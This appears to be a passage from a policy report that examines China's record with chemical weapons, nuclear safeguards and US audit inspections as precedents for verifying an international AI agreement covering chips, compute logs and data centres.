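The Verification Annex makes no exception for inspectors in their own country, so on its wording a Chinese inspector would have full protection even in China. But China could reject a Chinese citizen when it received the list of inspectors. The International Court of Justice advised in 1989 that the 1946 UN convention protects an expert even against the expert's own country, unless that country has made a reservation on the point. China has not, so a Chinese expert on a UN mission would have a good legal claim to protection, though the expert might not want to test it.

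Locally hired drivers and interpreters are worse off. The 1986 regulations give an embassy's service staff immunity for official acts only if they are neither Chinese citizens nor permanent residents. Under the Vienna Convention, the host must not interfere unduly with an embassy's work when exercising its powers over local staff, but this would give little protection to an interpreter facing arrest. The Verification Annex protects inspection assistants on the agreed list, so an inspectorate could protect foreign interpreters by naming them as assistants. Chinese engineers who answered inspectors' questions would have no immunity.

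#### If only one side sends inspectors

States mostly respect diplomatic immunity because they benefit from it too. Higgins (1985) explains in *The Abuse of Diplomatic Privileges and Immunities* that almost every country that hosts a foreign embassy has its own diplomats in the other country and wants them to be safe. The 1986 regulations also let China reduce the privileges of diplomats from a country that gives Chinese diplomats fewer.

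Cai's demand for reciprocity could make American inspectors safer. If Chinese inspectors were working in Texas or Virginia, Beijing would have a reason not to detain American inspectors in Guizhou, because Washington could detain Chinese inspectors in return. If only China were inspected, American inspectors would have to rely much more on Beijing's wish to keep the agreement.

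## Chemical and nuclear inspectors in China

China has accepted two kinds of international arms control inspector by treaty. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects China's chemical industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, inspects some of China's civilian nuclear sites. China signed its agreement with the IAEA in September 1988, the same month it adopted the original State Secrets Law.

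### The record of chemical inspections

China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 and ratified it on 25 April 1997, four days before it took effect, according to the OPCW's *la République populaire de Chine*. The convention bans chemical weapons and requires states to declare industrial plants that could help make them. It sorts the relevant chemicals into schedules by risk. Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin, have almost no use except as weapons, and the convention lets few sites make them.

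In 2016 the OPCW carried out 39 inspections in China:

| What the site held or made | Inspections | Minimum notice | Normal limit on time at the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2: weapon ingredients and toxic chemicals with limited commercial uses | 8 | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3: dangerous chemicals that industry uses in bulk | 7 | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | 13 | 120 hours | 24 hours |
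| Chemical weapons abandoned by Japan | 11 | Separate rules | Separate rules |

The treaty limits inspections of Schedule 3 plants and other organic chemical plants to a combined 20 a year in any one country, and China reached that limit in 2016. Chinese industry has received more than 500 inspections in total, including 33 a year for three years since then, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement By the Head of the Chinese Delegation During the General Debate* (2025). A 2022 China Daily article gave a higher total, 593, which probably included visits to abandoned weapons. Those visits made up 107 of the 467 inspections in China by the end of 2016.

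These numbers are large but cover only a small part of the industry. China had a quarter of the world's declared industrial facilities, according to its own report for 2015, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*. The following year's report, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2016)*, put the worldwide total at 5,220. That suggests China had about 1,300, of which inspectors visited 28 in 2016. At that rate the average plant would be visited less than once every 40 years, though inspectors go to riskier plants more often. An AI inspectorate could visit each site much more often if it covered only a few dozen very large data centres, but not if it had to cover every site with 5,000 chips.

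The Chinese State Council's 1995 regulations on controlled chemicals require anyone who makes, trades or uses these chemicals to report data to the authorities and submit to official checks. China's domestic rules also set penalties, according to a summary by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The industry ministry runs the system and houses the office that deals with the OPCW. China Daily reports that a standing joint meeting coordinates the ministries involved.

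AI inspectors would need similar arrangements. A joint meeting could settle disputes between the commerce, security and data authorities before inspectors arrived.

Even well-established inspections can stop for reasons unrelated to secrecy. In July 2022, after the OPCW's Director-General had criticised China over industry inspections, China (2022) replied that it was working with domestic departments to resume them and asked the OPCW to respect its Covid-19 controls. Inspectors had to wait, although China did not claim that the controls cancelled its treaty obligations.

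### The weapons Japan left behind

Japanese forces abandoned large numbers of chemical weapons in China at the end of the Second World War. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires Japan to pay for destroying them and China to cooperate. China (2026) says it made an enormous concession by allowing the weapons to be destroyed on Chinese soil, and complains that Japan has missed four deadlines.

The two main counts roughly agree on how many items have been destroyed but differ on how many remain, because China also counts items that have not yet been declared. The OPCW (2024) reported that the parties had declared more than 127,000 items and destroyed over 105,000 of them. A month later, China (2024) said that about 400,000 items had been found in 18 provinces and that only a quarter of them, or about 100,000, had been destroyed.

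OPCW staff check the destruction by visiting the sites, using monitoring and recording equipment, and reading documents (OPCW, 2017). China has asked the organisation to do more of this checking. It has an obvious reason to, since the findings put pressure on Japan and reveal little about China's own capabilities. Its cooperation at these sites is therefore poor evidence of how it would treat inspectors looking for Chinese violations.

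### A routine industrial inspection

Suppose the OPCW selects a plant in Jiangsu that makes phosgene, a Schedule 3 chemical used in plastics. Under the convention's Verification Annex, the inspection would go as follows:

1. **Notice.** The OPCW tells the Chinese government at least 120 hours before the team reaches the plant. It names the site and the inspectors, all of whom China has already accepted.
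2. **Entry.** The team lands at an agreed airport, where officials can check its equipment against an approved list. Chinese escorts then take the team to the plant.
3. **Briefing.** Plant managers explain what the site makes, how it is laid out and what the safety rules are. They have at most three hours, so they cannot use up the visit with presentations.
4. **Tour.** Inspectors compare the tanks, pipes and reaction vessels with China's declaration and look for signs of undeclared weapons chemicals. If they want a photograph, they ask the hosts to take it. They can interview staff with Chinese officials present, and the officials can object to questions they consider irrelevant.
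5. **Records.** At a Schedule 3 plant, inspectors see production records only if they and the Chinese officials agree that the records would help.
6. **Sampling.** Inspectors can ask for a sample, which plant staff normally take. The team analyses it on site, and sending it to a laboratory elsewhere requires China's agreement.
7. **Report.** The team discusses its preliminary findings with the hosts within 24 hours of finishing. It writes a confidential, factual report within ten days, and China can attach comments.

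Inspectors take samples much less often than a reader of the treaty might expect. They did so in only one of the eight Schedule 2 inspections in China in 2016. They usually rely on what they see and read, and on whether the two are consistent.

The 24-hour limit would cause serious trouble if Chinese officials decided what was secret only after the team arrived, since a ruling can take weeks. Chemical inspections avoid this because the treaty and China's declarations set the visit's scope in advance. A short AI inspection would need similar preparation.

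### How the plant keeps its secrets

Managed access lets a host protect unrelated secrets during an inspection, as long as it still shows that it is complying with the treaty. The detailed rules are in the Verification Annex's part on challenge inspections, which one state can demand against another. They also apply to routine visits to "other organic chemical" plants. The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, turn off displays and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to whether certain listed chemicals are present. It can also ask inspectors to choose a few buildings at random instead of seeing all of them.

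If a drug company used an unusual catalyst, for example, it could cover the label on the drum and put away the recipe. Inspectors could still see that the equipment was unsuitable for nerve agents. If they needed a sample, their instrument could show only matches with weapons chemicals, which would confirm that the drum held no sarin ingredient without revealing the catalyst. When the host keeps inspectors away from something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing forbidden is there.

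The treaty's Confidentiality Annex protects what the inspectors do learn:

- The OPCW may ask only for the information it needs, and inspectors must work in the least intrusive way that lets them do the job.
- The host can point out equipment, documents and areas that it considers sensitive and irrelevant.
- Staff sign secrecy agreements that continue to bind them for five years after they leave.
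- Reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance.
- The Director-General must investigate suspected leaks and can punish the staff responsible.

This protection has a gap, because the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its own staff. If an inspector leaked a Chinese company's recipe to a competitor, the OPCW could dismiss the inspector without having to compensate the company for its losses. A company may tolerate that risk for a catalyst, but one that had spent billions of yuan training an AI model would probably want more protection.

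Some of these methods transfer easily to AI. A data centre could cover customers' names on server racks or let inspectors choose racks at random. But logging off the computers, which usually hides little of the evidence in a chemical plant, would hide most of what an AI inspector came to see.

### Challenge inspections

Any member state that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection at any site in that state, declared or not, and the target has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can block the request only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The host may get only 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the airport, but it can then take up to 108 hours to provide access inside the site's perimeter.

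No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in China or anywhere else. The United States has had apparent grounds to request one. The State Department has said in recent compliance reports that it could not certify China's compliance, citing research on drugs and toxins with possible military uses. China says that none of the inspections of its industry has left an issue needing further attention. Both statements can be true, because routine inspectors visit declared plants and the US concern is about research that may be happening elsewhere.

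No government has requested a challenge inspection under the convention. Governments may fear revealing their intelligence sources, finding nothing, or facing a request in return. When China signed the convention in 1993, it declared that states should not abuse challenge inspections to harm security interests unrelated to chemical weapons. An AI agreement with a similar procedure would have no example of China allowing such an inspection.

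The 108 hours would also matter more for AI, because a company could edit a compute log or move a model's weights to another site in minutes, while chemicals can leave traces in pipes and walls that a quick clean-up may not remove. Inspectors would need a way to preserve records before announcing a challenge, perhaps by having the data centre regularly deposit sealed copies.

### China's nuclear offer

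China told the IAEA in 1985 that it would open "some" civilian nuclear sites to inspection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. China was the last of the five recognised nuclear powers to make such an offer. The resulting agreement, which took effect in September 1989, is called a voluntary offer agreement because China did not have to accept safeguards, the IAEA's nuclear inspections and accounting checks.

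China gives the IAEA a list of peaceful facilities and can add or remove sites as it sees fit, according to the Spanish text of their agreement, *Acuerdo concertado el 20 de septiembre de 1988 entre la República Popular* (1989). The agency then selects which listed sites to inspect. China can later withdraw a selected site, or nuclear material from it, normally after giving notice. Either side can end the agreement with six months' notice.

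By April 2026 China had submitted 30 facilities, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). They include power and research reactors, a uranium enrichment plant and a production line for reactor fuel. The ministry does not say how many the agency has selected, though it mentions one, a new type of gas-cooled reactor in Shandong. The list excludes all military sites. It may well also leave out many civilian reactors, since China had 59 power reactors operating at the end of 2025, but that depends on whether one "facility" can contain several.

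At the selected sites, inspectors can read records, measure nuclear material and take samples, and some routine inspections can be unannounced. Their main task is accounting, which means comparing the material that should be at a site with what they find and reporting the unexplained difference with its margin of error. Compute accounting applies the same method to chip-hours instead of kilograms of uranium.

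The agreement also contains protections that an AI negotiator might copy. If China considers some design information especially sensitive, the agency must be willing to read it on premises in China and leave it there, as long as it can easily reread it. China can also ask the agency to draw a boundary around a commercially sensitive step in a process, and inspectors then account for what enters and leaves that area. For AI, inspectors might check how much computing power a job used without reading the training code.

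The agency may not publish what it learns or pass it to other governments, apart from limited reporting to its board. It needs China's consent to publish even a summary. An American government that wanted to examine the raw evidence itself would find this very restrictive.

### What states without nuclear weapons must accept

According to its text, China's agreement with the IAEA "necessarily" differs in purpose from agreements with states that have no nuclear weapons. Those states promised never to acquire such weapons when they joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors there look for violations of that promise. The treaty allows China to have nuclear weapons, and inspectors there check only that material at the chosen sites has not gone elsewhere without notice.

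| | China | A treaty member without nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Material covered | Material at civilian sites that China lists and the IAEA selects | All nuclear material in peaceful activities |
| Freedom to withdraw a civilian site | Yes, normally with notice | No general right |
| What a clean result means | Material at selected sites stayed in peaceful use, or China withdrew it under the agreement | All declared material stayed in peaceful use |

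The IAEA concluded for 2024 that material at selected sites in the five nuclear powers had stayed in peaceful use "or had been withdrawn from safeguards" as their agreements allowed, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. If an AI inspectorate could only report that a chip was still in a listed data centre or had lawfully left it, its reports would be of little use for detecting a secret training run.

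In March 2002, China also became the first nuclear-armed state to bring an additional protocol into force. Additional protocols give the IAEA more information and, in states without nuclear weapons, wider access, so that it can look for undeclared nuclear work. China's protocol mainly requires China to report more on its nuclear trade and cooperation with those states. These reports help the agency detect secret programmes in other countries, but the protocol does not open Chinese military sites.

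The wider duties are not universal in practice either. The IAEA reported that, as of June 2025, three members without nuclear weapons had still not brought the required safeguards agreements into force.

### What China says about intrusive inspection

China does not object to verification in principle. It supports a treaty to end the production of material for nuclear weapons, provided inspectors can verify it effectively and the same rules apply to everyone. It has agreed to host 11 monitoring stations and a laboratory for the treaty banning nuclear tests, and all but one of the stations are complete. These stations detect explosions from a distance, which is much less intrusive than searching a building.

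In its 2026 report, the foreign ministry says nuclear weapons inspections should be tied to a specific treaty rather than follow a universal template, and must not discriminate between countries or spread knowledge of how to make weapons. It also says that asking China to join disarmament talks with the United States and Russia at this stage is not "fair, reasonable, or realistic", because their arsenals are much larger. Beijing could make a similar argument about AI if it thought the United States had far more computing power.

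China told other members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that transparency should be voluntary, equal and compatible with national security. In March 2026 it took ambassadors and senior representatives from nearly 20 countries to a nuclear facility in Chongqing that it had abandoned before finishing construction. The visit could not show what China was doing at sites still in use, though it may have had diplomatic value.

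Chinese officials are also wary of inspection bodies that take on new powers. In its 2025 statement on chemical weapons, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs insisted that investigations of alleged chemical attacks stay strictly within the Chemical Weapons Convention. The ministry also wanted all member states to decide on any expansion of the OPCW's work on identifying attackers, but it called for changes to make industry inspections more effective. A Chinese negotiator would therefore probably accept detailed inspection rules more readily than a broad mandate that an AI inspectorate could interpret for itself.

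### How well the comparison holds for AI

#### Were the sites sensitive?

Many of the chemical plants have valuable trade secrets, and the enrichment plant on China's nuclear list uses technology that governments guard closely. So China has let foreigners inspect at least some sensitive industry.

But the comparison is much weaker on military sensitivity. Most inspected chemical plants make civilian products, and China's offer to open nuclear facilities to inspection excludes its weapons programme. An unreleased frontier model could serve a company's customers one month and the armed forces the next. Chinese leaders may also see the model as an advantage over the United States, and they are unlikely to see a pesticide production line that way. The closest nuclear equivalent would be inspection of the laboratories that design China's warheads, which China has never accepted.

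#### Were the obligations reciprocal?

The chemical treaty imposes the same basic duties on all its members, including the United States. OPCW inspectors also visit American plants, which meets the kind of demand for reciprocity that Cai Cuihong makes for AI. But the 1998 US law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids sending samples abroad for analysis. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask for the same exceptions, and if both countries had them, inspections could fail at the most important sites.

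The nuclear system is unequal in China's favour. China and the United States have voluntary agreements, while Japan, for example, must accept inspection of all its peaceful nuclear material. Neither the chemical nor the nuclear system shows that China would accept inspections that its main rival did not also face. In both systems, the inspectors work for an international body and China can reject individuals it distrusts, so giving American officials the right to enter Chinese data centres would be quite new.

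#### Does a chemical plant reveal as much as model weights?

An inspector who tours a chemical plant may learn something about how it works, but would still need money, equipment and skilled staff to build another. A thief who copied an AI model's weights and had enough computing power could use the model without the cost of training it. The danger depends on whether an inspection gives anyone a chance to copy the weights, which standing beside the server would not.

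A chip inventory is much closer to the existing precedents because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, seal and count again. Compute logs are a harder case. They resemble the production records that chemical inspectors read, but they may reveal more about customers and research, and a false entry leaves no physical trace. A Chinese official could reasonably cite the chemical and nuclear record to justify a chip count, but would need a different precedent for giving inspectors access to model weights.

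## The 2022 agreement on US audit inspections

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is an American body, unlike the international bodies that send chemical and nuclear inspectors to China. Congress set it up in 2002 to oversee the auditors of companies whose shares trade in the United States. Since 2022 it has inspected Chinese audit firms under an agreement with two Chinese authorities. China had blocked its inspections for more than a decade before that, partly by arguing that auditors' files could contain state secrets.

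Those files are working papers, the records an auditor keeps of the evidence behind its opinion on a company's accounts. They might include bank confirmations, copies of contracts and notes of conversations with managers. PCAOB inspectors read them to judge the auditor's work, so they learn only what the auditor wrote down or copied.

### From refusal to a partial deal

In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) issued rules that limited American access to audit working papers on national security grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). Audit firms in China then faced conflicting orders. Deloitte's Chinese firm refused a subpoena from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), citing Chinese secrecy law, and the SEC took the firm to court.

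The Chinese regulator, the CSRC, resolved the dispute by handing over the papers itself. Ropes & Gray (2013), an American law firm, reported that the CSRC announced its first planned handover in July 2013, almost a year after the SEC had asked for help with the Deloitte papers. National Law Review adds that the CSRC supplied logs of the documents, or parts of documents, that it had withheld as state secrets. The SEC dropped the case in January 2014. Such a log would also be useful to an AI inspector, because it shows how much is missing and on what grounds.

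In May 2013 the PCAOB signed a memorandum with the CSRC and China's finance ministry. It let the PCAOB request audit papers when investigating possible wrongdoing, but not conduct routine inspections. Han Kun describes it as covering only papers that contained no state secrets. By April 2020, according to the CSRC, China had supplied the papers of 14 companies. More than 100 Chinese companies were trading on US exchanges when the memorandum was signed.

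Routine inspections were harder to arrange. The two sides agreed on a pilot in 2016, and China helped the PCAOB inspect one firm the following year. The PCAOB concluded that it was not getting enough access, and the talks stalled. According to Han Kun, the PCAOB insisted on entering China to inspect firms alone or jointly, while China insisted that the PCAOB rely entirely on Chinese regulators.

China then softened its position a little. Yi Huiman, then head of the CSRC, told Caixin Global (2020) that working papers had to be shared through cooperation between regulators and in line with secrecy rules, but that joint inspections were normal international practice. That August, China sent the PCAOB its fourth proposal for a joint inspection, according to China's State Council.

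The PCAOB's main complaint was that Chinese officials insisted on reviewing the papers before its inspectors could see them. But Flook (2021), in *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations*, quotes the PCAOB as saying it had faced similar legal requirements elsewhere and had reached agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities. Prior review therefore did not by itself rule out an agreement. In the PCAOB's view, Chinese officials kept taking positions that stopped any agreement from being completed or carried out.

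### The delisting threat

In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted that employees had invented much of its sales. The next month the Senate passed a bill on foreign auditors, which became law in December as the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. It required the SEC to ban trading in companies whose foreign audit firms the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, could not "completely" inspect for three consecutive years. According to Xinhua, the CSRC, China's securities regulator, objected that the bill politicised securities regulation.

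In December 2021 the PCAOB formally determined that Chinese authorities were obstructing its inspections. It named 35 firms in mainland China and 28 in Hong Kong, according to Conventus Law's *Agreement could resolve conflict over PCAOB inspection of auditors*. Many had no listed clients, but Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* (2022) counts 15 that did, with more than 160 clients together worth about US$1.5 trillion. The first bans would have come in 2024, and the Senate had passed another bill to bring them forward by a year.

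China began to cooperate before it signed the agreement. The PCAOB opened three investigations in March 2022, and in April the CSRC started passing on the documents the PCAOB requested. The same month, the CSRC published draft confidentiality rules that dropped a requirement that Chinese officials carry out most of any on-site inspection.

The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, credited Congress, saying in December 2022 that the access was possible only because of the leverage the law had created, according to Mondaq. The CSRC attributed the result to mutual respect, professionalism and pragmatism. Williams's explanation is more convincing. More than ten years of talks had produced the papers of 14 companies and one unsatisfactory pilot, whereas China signed a far broader agreement 20 months after the law passed. The Congressional Research Service also thinks the law "likely prompted" the deal.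 But Chinese regulators still had to find terms that complied with Chinese law, and US pressure alone would not have supplied those.

### The Statement of Protocol

The PCAOB, the CSRC and China's finance ministry signed the agreement, called the Statement of Protocol, on 26 August 2022. The SEC has not published the text, reportedly at China's request, so outsiders have to compare each side's account. The PCAOB published its *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the day of signing, and the SEC answered questions about the agreement in its *Statement of Protocol*. Hogan Lovells' *New audit agreement reached by China and U.S* compares these with the CSRC's statements.

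| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing audits | The PCAOB alone chooses, without consulting Chinese authorities | Both sides discuss inspection plans in advance |
| Working papers | Inspectors see complete papers with nothing blacked out | Inspectors get the papers through Chinese regulators |
| Sensitive data | Inspectors can view all of it, some of it under view-only rules | Special procedures apply to certain data, such as personal information |
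| Interviews | The PCAOB questions staff directly | Chinese officials take part and assist |
| Passing information on | The PCAOB can send what it needs to the SEC | The agreement sets terms for the use of information |
| Reciprocity | Little mentioned | Each side can inspect audit firms in the other's territory |

The American and Chinese accounts differ most on what Chinese officials do, but they are easier to reconcile than they look. The PCAOB can choose which audits to inspect on its own and then notify the CSRC, which must arrange delivery of the audit papers. The CSRC says the first round worked this way. American officials also accept that the papers pass through the CSRC, although they say less about it. Chinese officials therefore have a chance to read the requested papers before the inspectors do.

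Likewise, in "direct" interviews PCAOB staff ask their own questions, but Chinese officials are involved. Miller Canfield's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection* notes that PCAOB stenographers can make the official transcript, so the inspectors do not depend on a Chinese record of what a witness said. The officials' involvement may still not matter much when the question is whether an accountant checked a bank balance, but it would probably keep an engineer from saying anything about a secret training run.

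Chinese and US accounts of the agreement differ more seriously on sensitive material. Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine, claimed that Chinese companies would not have to provide audit papers related to national economic security. The SEC said the agreement did not allow anything to be withheld or redacted for any reason. Both statements can be true only if such material never enters the audit papers, and Chinese officials have worked to keep it out.

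#### View-only review

In view-only review, an inspector may read a document in a controlled room but may not copy or remove it. The agreement applies this procedure to "restricted data", including information that identifies people. For example, if a working paper listed a company's employees with their identity numbers, the inspector could read the whole list under supervision, but the copy sent to the United States could omit it.

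According to the SEC, the PCAOB can keep any information it has reviewed, including restricted data, if it needs that information to support its findings. An inspector who found that an auditor had invented ten of the employees could therefore keep the evidence for those ten. Winston & Strawn says the PCAOB can also transfer restricted data to the SEC.

The CSRC has said only that it gives such data special treatment. Hogan Lovells asked at the time whether Chinese officials might redact the data before the papers left for Hong Kong, or require a data export assessment for each transfer. The PCAOB had already used view-only review in other countries, so it was not a special concession to China.

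### The first inspections

More than 30 PCAOB staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November 2022. They inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen from mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong, and reviewed eight of their audits. The PCAOB described the work in a second *FACT SHEET* (2022) that December.

The PCAOB first selected five audits. After the firms had explained more about their work, it added one audit from each firm where the firm had assisted another auditor. It added an eighth because of something one of the firms disclosed on the first day. These additions are a better test of whether the PCAOB could choose audits freely than the original five, because the Chinese authorities could not have prepared for them before the inspectors arrived.

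The PCAOB also picked audits of kinds that China had refused to open to inspection, such as those of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries. It did not name the eight companies. The Congressional Research Service had reported in September that the first selections included no state-owned companies managed by the central government. The state-owned companies may have belonged to local governments, or the PCAOB may have added a centrally managed one later.

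Inspectors read thousands of pages. To test the agreement, they requested two transfers of documents, one halfway through and one at the end, and China met both deadlines. The PCAOB had given the CSRC a list of witnesses for its investigations on 22 August, four days before the signing, and finished taking their testimony on 11 November as planned. It reported that Chinese authorities had withheld and redacted nothing.

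On 15 December the PCAOB withdrew its 2021 determination. SEC chair Gary Gensler noted in the SEC's *Statement on PCAOB’s Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms in China* (2022) that this restarted the three-year countdown. He stressed that the decision was about inspectors' access, not the quality of the audits, in which they had found numerous deficiencies.

The CSRC welcomed the decision the next day but described the inspections differently. Its statement, which appears in Mondo Visione's *China Securities Regulatory Commission Officials Answered Reporter Question Regarding Progress In China-U.S* (2022), said that the Americans had obtained the papers "through the Chinese regulator" and that Chinese officials had given certain data "proper treatment" under the agreement. Each government could thus tell its own public that it had kept control. An AI agreement might need to give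 governments the same freedom, although two public versions of the rules would be risky for an inspector who relied on the wrong one.

The first round of inspections, held in Hong Kong, showed that Chinese officials would send files out to American inspectors, but not yet that they would let those inspectors into an office in Beijing. The Congressional Research Service noted that the location kept the inspectors at a distance and arguably let China control what they saw and whom they met. National Law Review pointed out that visits to the mainland would remain important.

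### Results and later record

The PCAOB published the two inspection reports in May 2023. It found serious deficiencies in all four KPMG Huazhen audits it reviewed and in three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. Such a deficiency means the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion, though the company's accounts may still have been correct. The PCAOB said these high rates were consistent with first inspections in other countries.

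Williams said that the two firms audited about 40%, by market value, of the US-listed companies with mainland or Hong Kong auditors, and that inspections in 2023 would raise the share covered by inspections to 99%. A few firms audit most of this market, so the PCAOB could cover nearly all of it quickly.

The PCAOB imposed the first fines in November 2023. PwC's Hong Kong firm paid US$4 million and its mainland firm US$3 million for failing to stop large numbers of staff from sharing answers to internal training tests. The PCAOB also fined a smaller firm, Shandong Haoxin, US$750,000 over a false audit report, and penalised four of its staff. China let the agreement continue after it had led to these penalties as well as inspections.

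In December 2022, two weeks after the PCAOB withdrew its determination, Congress amended the law to cut the period before a trading ban from three years to two. The PCAOB must reconsider at least once a year whether a foreign government is blocking its inspections. In December 2025 it had no determinations in effect, according to its *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*.

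That is a good record, but its main source is the PCAOB. Neither government publishes the requests, any refusals, or the discussions between officials. Because the PCAOB's success is measured by its access, it also has some reason to describe that access favorably, though it was quite willing to accuse China of obstruction in 2021.

The arrangement now depends as much on American willingness to inspect as on Chinese consent. The SEC (2026) approved a PCAOB budget 9.4% below the previous year's. The board's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, supports reassessing the inspection programme, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026). Neither is aimed at China, but if the PCAOB inspected less, China would have less reason to fear a determination. China would likewise have less reason to fear the findings of an AI inspectorate that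 lost its funding.

### How secrets stayed out of the files

Chinese officials once said that audit working papers might contain state secrets. American officials doubted this, and in May 2022 YJ Fischer, who ran the SEC's international office, called the claim "questionable at best" in a speech excerpted in *China-Based Companies* (2022). In August 2022 Chinese officials said that the papers generally do not contain state secrets, though the law had changed little since their earlier claim. CFO Brew (2022) quotes the CSRC as saying that the papers also do not contain large amounts of user data.

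China had already made a similar change for Hong Kong. According to Yiu, a reporter at the South China Morning Post, China's finance ministry gave the city's audit regulator the papers of seven companies and promised those of another four. Chinese authorities had until then regarded these papers as state secrets. This suggests that officials had some discretion over what counted as secret, and that a good enough reason could persuade them to use it.

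They also made sure that fewer secrets reached the auditors.

#### Screening by the company

Companies decide what to show their auditors, and Chinese rules require them to check it for secrets first. Davis Polk expected decisions about secret material to fall partly to the audited company. Hogan Lovells concluded that some restricted data might never reach the accounting firm. An inspector could therefore read the entire audit file without seeing that data.

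China put this on a firmer footing in February 2023, when the CSRC, the finance ministry and the national secrecy and archives administrations issued new confidentiality rules for companies that list abroad. The rules replaced those of 2009 and took effect on 31 March 2023. They also cover Chinese businesses that list through a foreign holding company, as many technology companies do. Their main requirements are:

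- A company needs approval before it gives an auditor or a foreign regulator any document containing state secrets or work secrets, and must report the approval to the secrecy administration.
- If it is unclear whether a document is secret, the company has to ask the authorities.
- The company gives its auditor a written statement of how it has applied these rules.
- Working papers produced in mainland China stay there unless the authorities approve their transfer abroad.
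- Companies and auditors need consent from the CSRC or another competent authority before they cooperate with a foreign inspection.

The final rules, like the 2022 draft, no longer require Chinese officials to lead on-site inspections. They are consistent with the general ban on sending securities documents abroad without approval, and give companies and auditors a procedure for obtaining that approval.

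Screening is limited in auditing because an auditor needs evidence. If a state oil company refuses to show its auditor where it stores its fuel, the auditor can probably manage with a summary as long as the fuel is a small part of the company's assets. If it is a large part, the auditor cannot honestly approve the accounts. The SEC does not accept accounts with a qualified opinion of that sort, so a company that hides too much loses its listing anyway.

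#### Removing sensitive companies

The other method was to remove the most sensitive companies from the American market. Fischer had suggested in the same speech that China could voluntarily delist companies it considered "too sensitive to comply" and let the others stay.

On 12 August 2022, two weeks before the signing, five state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They were PetroChina, China Life, the aluminium producer Chalco, Sinopec, and Sinopec's Shanghai subsidiary. Jones Day's *U.S. and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials* notes that the SEC had already identified all five under the 2020 law. China Eastern and China Southern, two state-owned airlines, followed in January 2023.

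The companies gave commercial reasons for delisting, such as the cost of keeping a listing that few investors used. These reasons are believable because their shares also traded in Shanghai and Hong Kong, but the timing suggests that the negotiations probably played a part. If China removed the companies deliberately, it gave up little and made the agreement much easier to sign.

That August, Williams said she would still want to inspect earlier audits of companies that had since delisted, because investors could already have lost money to fraud. But those audits become less important each year.

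### What an AI agreement could borrow

The penalty threatened by the 2020 law probably offers the most useful lesson. It was automatic, since a PCAOB determination would oblige the SEC to act, and it applied to a whole jurisdiction. If Chinese officials blocked one sensitive audit, every company with a Chinese auditor could lose its listing. Private companies with nothing to hide therefore had a strong reason to want their government to give way. An AI agreement could work similarly if a refusal at one data centre counted against every company in the country.

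Under an AI treaty, it would be harder to agree on who judges compliance. The PCAOB carried out the audit inspections and also judged whether China had obstructed them. Beijing tolerated this because the United States was entitled to set conditions for its own stock exchanges. It would be much less likely to let an American agency decide whether China had broken a treaty, and Washington would hardly let a Chinese agency judge American compliance.

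The PCAOB's freedom to choose what it inspects would carry over well to AI inspections. Suppose China declares 40 data centres, one of them hides a forbidden training run, and inspectors have time for eight. They have a one in five chance of visiting the right site if they choose at random, but almost none if Chinese officials can steer them. The PCAOB chose the kinds of file it had previously been refused, which should work better than choosing at random because a government is more likely to hide things where it has resisted inspection before.

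An AI inspectorate could also test an agreement the way the PCAOB tested this one. The PCAOB wrote down its criteria for complete access, carried out inspections, and only then decided in China's favour. The decision came less than four months after the agreement was signed.

View-only rooms could also be used for some AI records, but inspectors would need the right to keep restricted data that supports a finding, as the PCAOB can. Without that right, an inspector who read a suspicious compute log in a Chinese data centre would have only their memory of it as evidence, and the other side could deny their account.

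### Where the comparison fails

Audit inspections worked partly because both sides could say that the files contained no secrets. An auditor can check most companies' accounts without seeing anything classified. AI inspectors would often need to see the sensitive material itself, and they could not rule out a forbidden job from a compute log with gaps. The screening that made the audit agreement possible would therefore prevent inspectors from verifying compliance with an AI agreement.

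When PetroChina left the New York Stock Exchange, American investors could no longer buy its shares there, so the PCAOB had less need to check its auditor. Its departure solved much of the problem for both countries. But an AI developer that withdrew from inspection and kept training models would create the danger that an AI agreement was meant to prevent. Such an agreement would therefore have to cover the companies that China most wanted to exempt.

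China also wanted something that the United States could take away. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 200 Chinese companies worth US$1.3 trillion traded on American exchanges in 2022, and China still valued those exchanges as a place to raise money. An equivalent for AI is hard to find. The obvious candidate is access to advanced American chips, but the United States already restricts it, and China has been trying to reduce its dependence on them. The United States could only threaten to withdraw access that China already had, so it would probably have to offer some first. For example, it could license certain chips to companies that accepted inspection and withdraw the licences if China obstructed the inspections.

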